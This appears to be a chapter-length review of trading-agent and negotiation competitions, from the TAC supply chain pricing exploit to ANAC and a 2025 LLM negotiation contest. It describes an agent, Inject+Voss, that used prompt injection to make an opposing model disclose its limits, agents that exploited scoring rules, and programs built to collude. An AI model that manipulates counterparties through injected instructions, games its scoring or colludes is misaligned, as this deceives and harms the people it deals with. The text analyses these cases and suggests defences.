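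The rankings are weak evidence of which program was best. Stone and Greenwald describe the top four programs of 2000 as statistically tied, and the published scores support this. Over 13 games each, ATTac averaged 3,398 points and RoxyBot 3,283. That lead of 115 points is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 195. Pier Luca Lanzi and Alessandro Strada analysed the 2001 preliminary rounds and found groups of stronger and weaker programs but no single clear winner, even though most programs had played hundreds of games.

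The tie also weakens Stone and Greenwald's conclusion that a successful agent must predict prices and adapt to them. They based this partly on the top three programs of 2000, which all had some way of anticipating expensive hotels. But UmbcTAC, which tied with those three, mostly reacted to current prices. Its main advantage was speed, as it updated its information every 4 to 6 seconds while competitors reported delays of 8 to 20. A year later, livingagents won without adapting its flight or hotel choices during a game.

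Most of the successful programs also relied on rules of thumb that suited this particular game. In 2000, ATTac tried to hold four rooms of a type if they cost no more than $10 and two if they cost no more than $20. Its designers chose these numbers without detailed testing. T1's designers tuned their price thresholds on the practice rounds, and T1 came last in the final, when prices behaved differently.

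ATTac valued an item by comparing the best plan that included it with the best plan that didn't. This method is more general, and would work for a camera or a holiday, but it needs a value for every possible combination of items. The game supplied those values, and Stone and colleagues admit that a real client might not be able to.

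## The supply chain game and its exploited pricing rule

The supply chain game, which joined the Trading Agent Competition in 2003, had a flaw that agents could exploit by placing an ordinary order on the first day. That made the exploit harder to ban than one in the travel game, where a team found that its programs could create money by selling tickets to one another and the organisers banned the trick.

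### Assembling computers

In the supply chain game, six agents each run a factory that assembles personal computers. The game lasts 220 simulated days of 15 seconds each. A computer needs a processor, a motherboard, memory and a hard disk, and the compatible combinations make 16 models. Each day an agent asks suppliers for quotes, accepts or rejects their offers, schedules production and bids for customers' orders. The agent with the highest profit wins, and leftover stock has no value.

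In 2003, average demand started anywhere between 80 and 320 customer requests a day and then drifted up or down, so an agent that bought all its parts at the start had to guess how many computers it could sell.

### Half price on the first day

A supplier could normally make 500 units of a component a day. The program that ran it set prices by how much of that capacity was still free before the delivery date:

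price = base price × (1 − 0.5 × free capacity / (500 × days to delivery))

Suppose a part has a base price of 100, an agent wants delivery in 30 days, and the supplier can make 15,000 units in that time.

| Units already reserved | Free capacity | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 50 |
| 6,000 | 9,000 | 70 |
| 12,000 | 3,000 | 90 |

On the first day nobody had reserved anything, so every part cost half its base price, the lowest possible price, for any delivery date. The price did not depend on the size of the order itself, so an agent could buy 12,000 units at 50 each, while the next agent would pay 90 each for the rest. Customers' maximum prices for a finished computer ranged from 75% to 125% of its parts' combined base price, so buying parts at 50% looked safely profitable.

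*Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, by Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues on the University of Michigan team behind the agent Deep Maize, describes how quickly entrants exploited this pricing rule. In its first qualifying game, in June 2003, the University of Texas's TacTex asked every supplier for 8,000 units of each component. By the second practice round, in mid-July, most agents were placing very large first-day orders, including all nine that finished above Deep Maize. Nobody discussed the tactic on the competition's message boards, but the game server published a log of every agent's actions after each game, so rivals could see what the leaders were doing.

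Each agent had a good reason to order heavily and early, because other agents' orders used up capacity and made waiting more expensive. Together they bought far more parts than they would need if customer demand turned out to be low. When it did, they had already spent the money, so they cut their computer prices to get rid of the stock, and all of them could lose money. Heavy ordering also left some agents with plenty of one part and none of another, which stopped their production.

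### A request for 85,000 parts

The Michigan team had designed Deep Maize to respond to changing demand, but this was little use if every agent bought all its components on the first day of the game. The team had noticed the flaw in the rules but at first didn't exploit it, to avoid encouraging other teams to do the same. For the second day of the semi-finals, it tried to stop the other teams from exploiting the flaw.

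Deep Maize asked each supplier for 85,000 units of each component by day 30. That was 170 days of production, so the supplier couldn't deliver it in time. Under the rules, the supplier replied with two offers, one for the units it could make by day 30 and one for the full quantity much later. It reserved the capacity for both offers until the next day, so any agent whose request it considered afterwards got a useless offer. Deep Maize then accepted the smaller delivery, at most 14,000 units, instead of the full order.

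The organisers had foreseen requests like this and penalised agents that turned down offers by giving them lower priority with suppliers. The Michigan team decided the penalty was worth accepting because most rivals cared mainly about the first day.

The block was incomplete because suppliers processed the agents' requests in random order, so some got in before Deep Maize's. It still made a large difference. Midway through the first blocked game, someone asked in the competition's chatroom why they couldn't get hard disks. In the semi-final heat without Deep Maize, the agents' first-day orders came to 70,744 units per supplier and component, about 64% of what a supplier could make in the whole game. In Deep Maize's heat, they came to 27,377, or 25%.

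On average, agents in the blocked heat earned $7.02 million, while those in the other heat lost $17.51 million. Deep Maize finished second in the final, behind McGill University's RedAgent, which depended less on the first day because it bought parts throughout the game.

The two heats had different entrants and different demand, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of blocking. Across all semi-final and final games, agents averaged a profit of $3.97 million with blocking and a loss of $4.02 million without it, but the difference was only marginally significant. After adjusting for demand, the averages were a profit of $5.20 million with blocking and a loss of $1.41 million without it. Blocking seemed to help when demand was low and to hurt when demand was very high, since agents could then have sold the extra stock.

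### Which mixes were stable

The Michigan researchers then tested the idea under controlled conditions, using empirical game-theoretic analysis as IBM's group had for double auctions. They made two versions of Deep Maize that differed only on the first day, when one ordered heavily and the other treated it as a normal day. They ran at least 30 games for every mix of the two, with and without a blocking agent.

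| | No blocking agent | One blocking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stable mixes | 4 of the 6 agents order heavily | 0, 2 or 4 of the other 5 order heavily |
| Chance of ordering heavily, if all agents choose at random with the same probability | 82% | 3% or 99% |
| Average profit in those equilibria | −$9.59 million | $5.92 million or $7.01 million |
| Most an agent could gain by changing its choice | $10.6 million | $0.97 million |

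Without blocking, each extra agent that ordered heavily reduced the group's total profit by about $20.9 million, yet ordering heavily was still the rational choice for most agents. With a blocker present, the choice hardly mattered. Almost every agent could try to order heavily and still make money, because most of the orders failed.

Blocking could be in an agent's own interest. When the researchers let agents choose it as a third strategy, every stable mix included one to three blockers. Wellman, Estelle and colleagues (2005) conclude in *Strategic Interactions in a Supply Chain Game* that blocking, though meant to stop rivals from getting what they wanted, made those rivals better off.

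That conclusion covers only the manufacturers. When they had too many parts, they sold computers cheaply, so some of the improvement probably came from customers paying higher prices. The experiment also used variants of a single program, while the real entrants differed in much more than their first-day orders.

### The repairs of 2004 and 2005

For 2004 the organisers changed the suppliers' pricing formula, divided customer demand into segments and charged agents for storing parts and computers. Agents still ordered heavily in the qualifying round, so the organisers raised the storage charge fivefold. Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman report in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition* that even after that increase, first-day orders in games without blocking were 14% higher than in 2003.

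The new formula did end Deep Maize's version of blocking, because the partial deliveries it relied on were now very expensive. In the final, an entry called FreeAgent blocked rivals in a different way. Like everyone else, it bought processors cheaply on the first day, and these make up about half the cost of a computer's parts. It used its first-day requests for the other parts only to block rivals, then bought those parts later at an average of 88% of their base price.

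Three of the other finalists had a backup plan and placed large orders the next day, when most of the capacity was free again. Two of them came second and third. The other, SouthamptonSCM, failed to get matching sets of parts and finished last with a large amount of unsold stock. Deep Maize, whose designers had invented the tactic a year earlier, ended up with thousands of processors it couldn't use and lost $5.12 million a game. Botticelli turned down its first-day offers and stayed inactive for most of the game, but still finished fourth.

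FreeAgent won with an average profit of $10.28 million. Blocking helped by crippling some competitors, but FreeAgent's lead over the next two agents, which paid less for their parts, came from selling its computers at higher prices.

Kiekintveld and colleagues then tested whether any storage charge would have worked. They simulated 2,670 games over six months, with agents that could choose how much to order on the first day. Higher charges did reduce orders, but at the level used in the tournament the stable mixes of strategies still committed at least a third of the suppliers' capacity on day one, and the target was below roughly a fifth. They projected from the trend that an annual charge of 320% of a part's value would be enough, but when they simulated that charge, orders stayed well above the target and nearly every agent lost money. *Empirical mechanism design* (Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld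 and Wellman, 2006) likewise found that no reasonable charge would have worked.

Ordering first remained attractive, probably because the charge made parts expensive to keep but not to order early. An agent could order on the first day and ask for delivery months later.

In 2005 the organisers fixed the cause of the extreme early orders by changing how suppliers behaved. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games* (Kiekintveld, 2008) reports that this substantially reduced the incentive for such orders, and they stopped dominating the game. One team had exploited the flaw in its first game, most of the field was exploiting it within about a month, and the practice had continued despite a new price formula and two rounds of storage charges.

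Any marketplace that admits agents built to maximise profit should expect something similar. Its operator may also have less time and freedom than the competition's organisers, who could replace the rules between seasons and had complete records of every agent's actions. Meanwhile, real buyers and sellers would be losing money. Fees and penalties are the easiest repairs to add, but agents in the supply chain game treated both as costs. Operators can learn more by simulating a proposed rule with agents that are free to change their strategy, as the Michigan team did, than by checking how the current agents respond to it.

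### Agents that did better than their rankings

With first-day ordering under control, researchers could compare how well agents played the rest of the game. For *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007) collected programs that teams had released after the 2005 and 2006 tournaments and ran more than 12,000 games. To save time, they had the agents play in pairs that shared a strategy, which cut the number of possible mixes of six strategies from 462 to 56.

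For 2005, they found an equilibrium in which agents pick a program at random with these probabilities:

| Program | Result in the 2005 tournament | Share in the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| TacTex | First | 11% |
| Mertacor | Third | 38% |
| Deep Maize | Fourth | 6% |
| MinneTAC | Fifth | 6% |
| PhantAgent | Out in the semi-finals | 40% |
| GoBlueOval | Out in the quarter-finals | 0% |

All the programs used in an equilibrium earn the same, so their shares are not scores. But a program with a large share must keep earning well when many others use it, which a tournament doesn't test. PhantAgent suffered least from meeting copies of itself. Mertacor was strong in almost every mix. In 30 of the 35 mixes that lacked it, the most profitable change any agent could make was to switch to Mertacor.

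The researchers also ranked eleven programs from 2005 and 2006 by how well each would do against an equilibrium of the best 2006 programs. The version of TacTex that won in 2005 came last, earning $5.96 million less than the programs in the equilibrium. The 2005 Mertacor came fourth, ahead of the Deep Maize version that finished third in the 2006 final. The Deep Maize version from the 2006 semi-finals tied for first. The Michigan team had replaced it before the final on a hunch about what the other finalists would do, and Kiekintveld thinks simulations with older programs might have prevented the mistake.

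These rankings have their own bias. Pairing the agents meant that every program faced at least one copy of itself, and nearly all did badly in large groups of copies. Kiekintveld suggests that identical programs make the same forecasts and crowd into the same parts of the market. Tournament entrants had no reason to prepare for playing against copies of their own program. The simulations also prevented TacTex from learning between games, which it had done in the tournaments.

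The method gives better evidence of progress than the travel game's yearly scores because old and new programs can play in the same games. An agent that switched to one of the top three 2006 programs gained $4.2 million to $5.3 million when the other agents played an equilibrium of 2005 programs under the 2005 rules.

### Markets that compete for traders

In 2007 the competition reversed the roles, so that entrants wrote the rules of a market and programs supplied by the organisers chose each day where to trade. Niu, Cai and colleagues (2009), in *What the 2007 TAC Market Design Game Tells Us*, reran the game with eight of the entries and 400 traders. Most traders used ZIP or a rule that repeats whatever was profitable before, and a few used GD or random prices. The traders learned from experience which markets earned them the most.

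Each market earned points for its share of the traders, its share of all the markets' profits, and the proportion of bids and offers it matched, but not for its efficiency.

This omission made it tempting to raise a market's success rate by matching traders less efficiently. Suppose two buyers will pay up to 100 and 70, and two sellers will accept 40 and 80. The efficient match pairs the buyer at 100 with the seller at 40, for a surplus of 60, and leaves the other two without a deal. A market can instead pair the buyer at 100 with the seller at 80, and the buyer at 70 with the seller at 40. Everyone then trades, so the success rate doubles to 100%, but the surplus falls to 20 + 30 = 50 and efficiency to 83%.

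Mertacor's market did something like this all day. The buyers and sellers with the most to gain from trading left early on, and the market scored lowest of the eight. Its matching rule was partly to blame, but it also discarded unmatched offers in a way that stopped their owners from making new ones.

IAMwildCAT, the tournament's winner, was more careful. It matched traders efficiently in the first rounds of each day, when the most valuable trades took place, and for volume afterwards. When it extended the volume phase, its success rate approached 100% and its efficiency dropped by 5%. It kept its best traders because most of them had finished trading by then. Competition between markets therefore discouraged inefficiency only when it hurt traders who could do better in another market.

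Fees also affected which traders a market attracted. PersianCat charged traders the entire difference between the price they had offered and the price they got, and quickly lost the most valuable ones. Registration fees mainly drove away traders who were unlikely to make a deal, which raised a market's success rate. Most entrants charged little at first to attract traders and raised their fees later. IAMwildCAT charged nothing until about day 85 of 500, and both it and a market called jackaroo raised their fees steeply in the last days, when losing traders no longer mattered. The organisers had limited the reward for this by scoring each day's profits as a share of the total.

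MANX copied the fees of the leading markets. This worked early on, when all the markets had similar traders, but failed once different kinds of traders had settled in different markets.

The organisers' own sample market, MetroCat, beat all eight entries in one-to-one games. It was a continuous double auction with one added rule, which rejected any bid or offer that past trading suggested was unlikely to find a match. MetroCat's designers had also designed the game, so they knew what it rewarded. Traders with little chance of a deal stayed registered with MetroCat and counted towards its market share, while the rule kept their unlikely offers from lowering its success rate. A marketplace that reports its registered users and its rate of completed deals could improve both figures in the same way without helping anyone to trade.

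## The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition

In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, two programs bargain over several issues at once, such as the brand, hard disk and monitor of a laptop. Buyers and sellers in the 2007 game's markets traded a single good, so they had only its price to settle. Delft University of Technology and Bar-Ilan University started the negotiation contest in 2010. Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues (2015), in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015*, report that seven teams entered the first contest and 24 entered the sixth.

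### Offers under a deadline

In the standard game, one program proposes a complete deal, and the other accepts it or proposes a different one. If they haven't agreed after three minutes, both score zero.

Each program has a private utility function with values between 0 and 1. In most years this is a weighted sum. Suppose a buyer gives the brand a weight of 0.5, the hard disk 0.3 and the monitor 0.2. A laptop with the best brand (1), a middling disk (0.5) and the worst monitor (0) is worth

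0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65

The seller has other weights, which the buyer's program never sees. It doesn't even know which monitor the seller would rather sell.

In many scenarios since 2011, deals have also lost value over time. The score is the deal's utility multiplied by *d*ᵗ, where *t* runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. One laptop scenario had a *d* of 0.424, so a deal worth 0.8 scored 0.52 if the programs took half the allowed time to reach it.

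### How fast to give way

A program usually starts by demanding nearly everything and lowers its demands as the deadline approaches. The standard formula for the utility it demands is

target = lowest + (highest − lowest) × (1 − *t*^(1/*e*))

This is Kasbah's price curve applied to the value of a whole deal, with 1/*e* in place of Kasbah's *N*. A small *e* makes a program stubborn. If a program's demands range from 1 down to 0.5, the targets are:

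| Strategy | *e* | Halfway | With 10% of the time left | At the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Linear | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Quick to concede | 2 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The stubborn program has conceded only 1/32 of its range by the halfway point, because 0.5⁵ = 1/32. But all three programs end at the same offer, so an opponent that never concedes can wait for it.

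### The parts of an agent and the early winners

The formula is a bidding strategy, which sets how much to demand. Hundreds of different deals may meet a target of 0.75, so a program also needs a way to pick the one its opponent is most likely to accept. Most entrants use an opponent model that counts how often the other side asks for each option. If a seller has proposed the small monitor in 18 of its 20 offers but keeps changing the brand, the monitor probably matters more to the seller than the brand does. The buyer's program can then give way on the monitor and insist on its preferred brand. The program also needs an acceptance rule. A common one accepts any offer at least as good as the one the program was about to make.

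The winners of the first three contests combined these parts differently. Agent K, from the Nagoya Institute of Technology, won in 2010. It used the average and spread of the opponent's past offers to estimate the best offer it could still get, and lowered its target towards that estimate. HardHeaded, from Delft, won in 2011 by conceding very little until late. Among deals that were about equally good for itself, it proposed the one its opponent model rated best for the other side. CUHKAgent, the 2012 winner, used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to make acceptable proposals without letting opponents exploit it.

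Later winners faced different problems because the organisers kept changing the rules. In 2013, programs could save what they had learned from one negotiation to the next. In 2014, some scenarios had around 10³⁰ possible deals, too many to list, and the value of one issue could depend on another. In 2015, each negotiation had three parties.

Jonker, Aydoğan and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC)*, draw three lessons from these years. Tough agents did better, opponent models mattered less than researchers had expected, and the simplest models worked best. The second lesson may not apply to shopping agents. Programs in the contest could exchange tens of thousands of offers in three minutes, so even random proposals would often include a deal that suited both sides. An LLM agent that messages a seller about a sofa can make only a few offers, so a good guess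 about what the seller wants helps it much more.

### The 2011 final

*Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) is the most detailed study of a single contest. Seven of its eleven authors had helped write agents that reached the final, though none of those agents came first or second.

Eighteen teams each submitted a program and a scenario. In every scenario, each program negotiated with every other program three times in each role, for a total of 16,524 negotiations. The best eight programs advanced to a final that used the eight scenarios their teams had submitted. The researchers later ran the final 30 times to reduce the effect of luck.

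Six of the scenarios were fairly easy because both sides could do well. In Car, a dealer and a buyer could choose among 15,625 combinations of extras, and each could get close to its maximum. The other two involved much more conflict. Energy had 390,625 possible deals between an electricity company and a large customer. Nice or Die had only three possible deals. Two gave one side a utility of 1 and the other 0.16, and the third gave both sides 0.3.

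| Program | Final score | Nice or Die | Energy | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.749 | 0.571 | 0.637 | 0.80 |
| Gahboninho | 0.740 | 0.546 | 0.682 | 0.78 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.686 | 0.300 | 0.543 | 0.77 |
| AgentK2 | 0.681 | 0.429 | 0.459 | 0.76 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.680 | 0.320 | 0.519 | 0.77 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.680 | 0.571 | 0.432 | 0.74 |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat | 0.678 | 0.425 | 0.509 | 0.75 |
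| ValueModelAgent | 0.617 | 0.137 | 0.037 | 0.79 |

The two hard scenarios, Nice or Die and Energy, largely decided the ranking. ValueModelAgent came last but would have come second without them. Its designers had programmed it never to accept a deal worth less than 0.7. In Nice or Die, that ruled out every deal except the one worth 1 to it and 0.16 to its opponent, and in Energy it almost never reached agreement.

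HardHeaded's lead over Gahboninho was bigger than the random variation between runs, but every run used the same eight scenarios. In the qualifying round, which had 18 scenarios and weaker opponents, Gahboninho had outscored HardHeaded, 0.756 to 0.708. AgentK2 was the 2010 winner under a new name, with the same strategy. It tied for fourth with three other programs, which suggests that the field had improved, although some of the rules had also changed.

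### How opponents change the result

Baarslag and colleagues also measured how much each finalist conceded. A program scored 0 if it only proposed its own favourite deal and 1 if it offered the other side's favourite. They tested each finalist against a program that conceded steadily and one that never conceded.

HardHeaded conceded only 0.04 to the steady conceder, while IAMhaggler2011 conceded 0.42. Conceding less clearly led to higher scores against this opponent, and differences in concession accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Against the program that never conceded, conceding more helped a little, but concession explained only 20% of the variation. Any deal with such an opponent is bad, but reaching no deal scores zero. In a tournament, accepting also gives a rival a high score.

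HardHeaded therefore needed opponents that would eventually concede. It averaged 0.913 against IAMhaggler2011, which averaged 0.611 in the same negotiations. Against a copy of itself, HardHeaded averaged only 0.576, and in the Energy domain the two copies never reached a deal. These results did not affect its ranking, because the rankings left out negotiations between copies of the same program.

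Gahboninho was more careful. It made a few small concessions at the start to see how the opponent reacted. It then conceded almost nothing more if the opponent seemed to be adapting, but gave way if the opponent stayed stubborn, to avoid ending with no deal. Two copies of Gahboninho averaged 0.713.

The researchers then used empirical game-theoretic analysis to see which programs people would choose if they could switch. With only the top three available, 92% of the possible starting mixes led to all eight players using Gahboninho. With all eight programs available, one mix was stable, with seven players using Gahboninho and one using Nice Tit-for-Tat, but only 37% of starting mixes led there. From the rest, players kept switching in a cycle. In a grocery scenario where good deals were scattered and hard to find, the most common end point was every player using IAMhaggler2011, which had finished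 a distant third.

### Learning from earlier meetings

Until 2013, the programs kept no information about an opponent after a negotiation ended. Renting's 2025 Leiden University thesis, *Learning in automated negotiation*, analyses the 2022 contest, in which programs could identify their opponents and keep records. Each of the 19 entries negotiated with every other entry 50 times, each time in a new, randomly generated scenario. Eleven entries used their records to change how they bargained.

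DreamTeam109Agent, the official winner on individual utility, became more willing to accept an opponent's offers if past negotiations with that opponent had gone badly. Tjaronchery10Agent started by refusing to concede, and conceded only if this had failed in its first three meetings with an opponent.

Renting reran the contest with one buggy entry repaired, and the top four programs all learned between negotiations. Across the field, the learners averaged 0.67 and the others 0.62. Different teams wrote the two groups of programs, so erasing the learners' records after every negotiation is a better test. Learning clearly helped some programs, such as DreamTeam109Agent, which dropped from 3rd to 17th without its records. But SmartAgent rose from last to 8th without its records, and ChargingBoul came first either way, so its lead did not depend on learning.

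The most surprising entry was MiCRO, which neither learns nor models its opponent. It ranks all possible deals from best to worst for itself and offers the best one first. Each time the opponent makes a new offer, MiCRO offers the next deal on its list. If the opponent repeats an old offer, MiCRO repeats one too. It therefore concedes in the smallest possible steps, and only in return for a concession from the opponent.

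MiCRO came tenth, with an average score of 0.640. It failed to reach a deal in 29% of its negotiations and averaged 0.10 against one opponent, ProcrastinAgent. But two copies of MiCRO averaged 0.820 each when negotiating with each other, and no other entry averaged more than 0.764 against it, so MiCRO against MiCRO is a Nash equilibrium. SuperAgent, a learner, formed the only other equilibrium in which both players use one fixed program, but each side averaged only 0.767.

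The tournament average treats every opponent as equally likely. That made sense in a contest where each team entered one program. Outside a contest, people would soon stop using the bad programs, so a program that earned its score against weak opponents would lose its advantage. The equilibrium analysis goes too far the other way, because it assumes that everyone knows all the results and chooses perfectly.

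To find out how much the ranking depended on which programs competed, Renting worked out the winner for each of the 524,268 groups of two or more that the 19 programs could form. Every program won at least one group, including SmartAgent. ChargingBoul won about two thirds of the groups it belonged to. Renting tried several other ways to rank negotiators and found none convincing. One difficulty is that methods such as chess ratings assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, which isn't true of bargaining programs.

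### Bargaining with people

In 2017 the competition added a league in which programs negotiate with people. According to *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020), the programs could make partial offers, state preferences, choose from prepared sentences and send emojis.

In the first two years, the organisers found a trade-off between an agent's success and how much people liked it. To study this further, they changed the structure of the repeated negotiations in 2019. Each person negotiated with the same agent three times in a row, for up to seven minutes each. The three negotiations were no longer identical, and both sides could gain more by linking the first with the third. An agent that bullied its partner in the first round might therefore do worse in the last. At least 25 people, recruited online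 and paid according to their results, negotiated with each agent.

Two agents, Dona and Draft, stood out for how they got information from people rather than for clever offers. Dona changed the screen to tell people to answer its questions with the emoji buttons, and they did. People also went along with Draft, which made them describe their preferences in a fixed order.

Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that people tend to accept changes an automated partner makes to the procedure, and they decided to fix the interface before the next contest. The tactic may not have hurt anyone, since an agent that knows what its partner wants can find deals that are better for both. But the agents were ranked only on their own points, and the same information helps an agent work out how little its partner will accept. An LLM agent could get this information by asking a series of friendly questions, without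 altering the screen.

### Where does the utility function come from?

The competition's organisers, like most tournament organisers, usually gave each program a utility function that was complete and correct by definition. Jonker and colleagues point out that people usually don't fully know their own preferences when they start to negotiate.

In their 2017 paper *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, Tim Baarslag, Michael Kaisers and others observed that hardly anyone used fully autonomous negotiators in practice, after decades of research. They wanted the field to work on representing users accurately, on relationships that last longer than one deal, and on trust. Trust depends partly on accurate representation, because a user has little reason to trust an agent that may have misunderstood what they want. MIT's team had reached a similar view about trust after the Kasbah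 trial.

The main league responded in 2019 by giving each program only a ranking of some possible deals, while still scoring it on the true utility of the deal it reached. A ranking doesn't show how much better one deal is than another. If a user prefers deal A to B and B to C, the deals' utilities might be 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2, or 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent should be willing to settle for B in the first case but hold out for A in the second.

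The winner, AgentGG, averaged 0.757, and the weakest of the 21 entries averaged 0.320. Aydoğan and colleagues take the top scores as a sign that programs can reconstruct enough of a utility function from partial information. That is true of the contest's utility functions, but the organisers generated each ranking from a simple weighted sum, so the rankings never contradicted themselves. A real shopper may rank two sofas one way on Monday and the other on Tuesday, or forget to mention that the sofa has to fit through a narrow door, and no statistical method can recover a preference that the user hasn't thought of yet.

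For 2020 the organisers planned to give programs very little information at first and penalise them for asking the user for more. This is closer to the real problem, because users lose some patience with every question. If the penalty is 0.01, a question is worth asking only if the answer is expected to improve the deal by more than 0.01.

A separate league uses the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate alliances. The game is too complex for anyone to calculate what a promise is worth. The 2019 entrants added negotiation to D-Brane, an existing program that plays without negotiating. When copies of each entry played against the original D-Brane, none did better than it, and the best scored 14.75 to D-Brane's 15.15. The deals the programs made often seem to have left them worse off.

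Oslo A, the top scorer when the entries played one another, asked other players to support moves it already planned to make. Its designers had also meant it to respond to other players' proposals, but that code didn't work. The bug probably helped, because a program that can't tell good deals from bad ones is safer if it never gives anything in return.

The competition has also added a supply chain league, which includes a track on collusion.

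### Prompts instead of programs

In February 2025 researchers at MIT ran a similar contest for language models. Entrants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts, which are instructions in ordinary language, and a language model did the bargaining. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) analyses more than 180,000 negotiations between the resulting agents. Dylan Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes the scenarios, in which a buyer and seller haggled over a chair, a landlord and tenant settled a rental contract, and a recruiter and job candidate agreed terms of employment. Entrants could first practise on the sale of a used lamp.

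The researchers scored each agent on the value it claimed for itself, the value the two sides created together, its efficiency and the impression it made on the other agent. They also measured each agent's warmth (how friendly and sympathetic it was) and dominance (how much it pushed its own interests).

Warmer agents had better results on all the main measures. Positive language, thanks and questions were more common in negotiations that ended in a deal. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value when they reached an agreement, but they had longer conversations, which were more likely to fail. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the agents. The Art of the Deal had instructions to win by ruthless tactics, but other agents walked away so often that it struggled to claim much value. Therapist 2.0 had instructions to build rapport above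 all else, then use everything it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well on every measure.

This only appears to contradict the older competition, from which Baarslag and colleagues concluded in a 2015 overview that being too nice does not pay. There, a "nice" program was one that made large concessions. It couldn't be friendly, because it could send only offers. Therapist 2.0 was friendly but still bargained hard. Both sets of results fit the advice to be pleasant and give up little.

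The evidence for warmth has two weaknesses. Entrants chose their own prompts, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. The overall ranking also rewarded agents for leaving a good impression, which favours warm agents. That impression was a language model's report of how satisfied it was, which matters to a user selling a chair only if it affects whether the deal goes through. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has no good alternative and cannot walk away.

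Before each negotiation, the overall winner, NegoMate, wrote an analysis, hidden from the other side, that listed its goals, how much each issue mattered and the point at which it should walk away. In effect, it built a rough utility function and reservation price from a written description, which the older programs never had to do. The organisers still supplied its preferences. Today's leading models reason before they answer by default, so writing such an analysis probably gives an agent less of an advantage than it did in early 2025.

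### Getting the other agent to talk

Another successful agent, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, slipping instructions into text that another model will read. It wrote a message that looked like an official instruction to make its opponent reveal the offers it was prepared to make. When the opponent then proposed something worse than those offers, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept that, a technique from the negotiation coach Chris Voss.

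Inject+Voss was among the best at claiming value, but it was in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, which lowered its overall rank. Vaccaro and colleagues see this as a sign that exploitation has a downside, but that downside came mostly from the scoring. The negotiations were all one-off, so no agent could refuse to deal with Inject+Voss again, and a user who cared only about price would have been satisfied with it.

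HardHeaded could send only offers, so, like a Kasbah agent, it couldn't disclose its limit. The simplest way to give an LLM agent similar protection is to withhold the user's maximum price from the model, so that the model can't reveal it, and have separate, ordinary code check each offer against that price.

Such a check would also catch plain mistakes. Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation* describes a language model buying an iPhone for a user who hoped to spend $500. The phone's usual price was about $1,000, and the model negotiated a discount and agreed to pay $900. A time-based program with a limit of $500 could not have accepted that price.

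### Language models against people and older methods

In *Understanding Economic Tradeoffs Between Human and AI Agents in Bargaining Games*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues had language models, Bayesian programs and 216 people play the same trading game, which had clear rules and known values. The Bayesian programs, an older kind of agent that updates its estimates of what others want after each response, gained the most, although other players often rejected their proposals. The people and the language models did about equally well overall, but the models made safer, more generous offers.

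Studies that compare language models only with people disagree. *LLM Rationalis?* tested four models and found that they fixed on extreme prices and adapted little to the other side, whereas people adjusted smoothly. It concluded that better models did not negotiate better. However, *Piearena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* (2026) presented language agents that outperformed trained business students. The newer result makes it hard to argue that the limits are fundamental, but agents designed for negotiation may do much better than a general model with a short prompt.

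None of these studies included HardHeaded, MiCRO or the competition's other leading programs. A fair test would have to give these programs and LLM agents the same source of preferences. A few lines of code like MiCRO's might well be hard to beat if the agents were given a utility function, but MiCRO couldn't draw up its list of deals if it had only a conversation with the user to work from.

Stanford HAI reports that in retail negotiations, buyers with agents weaker than the seller's paid around 2% more than buyers with equally capable agents. On a $500 phone that is $10, much less than the $400 that the iPhone buyer's agent overspent.

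## Collusion between programs

Organizers of the bargaining contests assumed that each program would seek the best deal for itself, but programs sometimes collude instead. Designers can build this in, as a University of Southampton team did for a 2004 tournament. Programs can also learn to collude without instruction, by finding through trial and error that they earn more when neither cuts its price.

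### Half the entries in one tournament

In the tournament's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperated earned 3 points each, and two who defected (betrayed each other) earned 1 each. A defector facing a cooperator earned 5, and the cooperator got nothing. Axelrod's two tournaments, which inspired the Santa Fe one, had each pair of programs play many times in a row. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both tournaments.

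For the tournament's 20th anniversary, Graham Kendall of the University of Nottingham and two colleagues ran it again. This time, random errors altered the players' moves in some games, and teams could enter more than one program. Southampton entered four teams of 28 programs each, which made up 112 of the 223 entries (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007, *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*).

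Every Southampton program opened with a fixed sequence of moves. One sequence identified a team's leader and another identified its ordinary members. An ordinary member that recognised its leader cooperated for the rest of the game, while the leader defected. Two ordinary members cooperated with each other. Against outsiders, ordinary members always defected and the leader played tit for tat.

In a 200-move game, two tit-for-tat players earn 600 points each. A leader playing one of its own members earns nearly 1,000, and the member earns almost nothing. An outsider playing an ordinary member earns only about 200. Each member therefore raises its leader's score and lowers the scores of the leader's rivals.

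A longer opening sequence makes recognition more reliable but uses up moves that could earn points. Random errors can also garble the sequence. The team used error-correcting codes, which add extra moves so that the other program can still recognise the sequence when one move is wrong.

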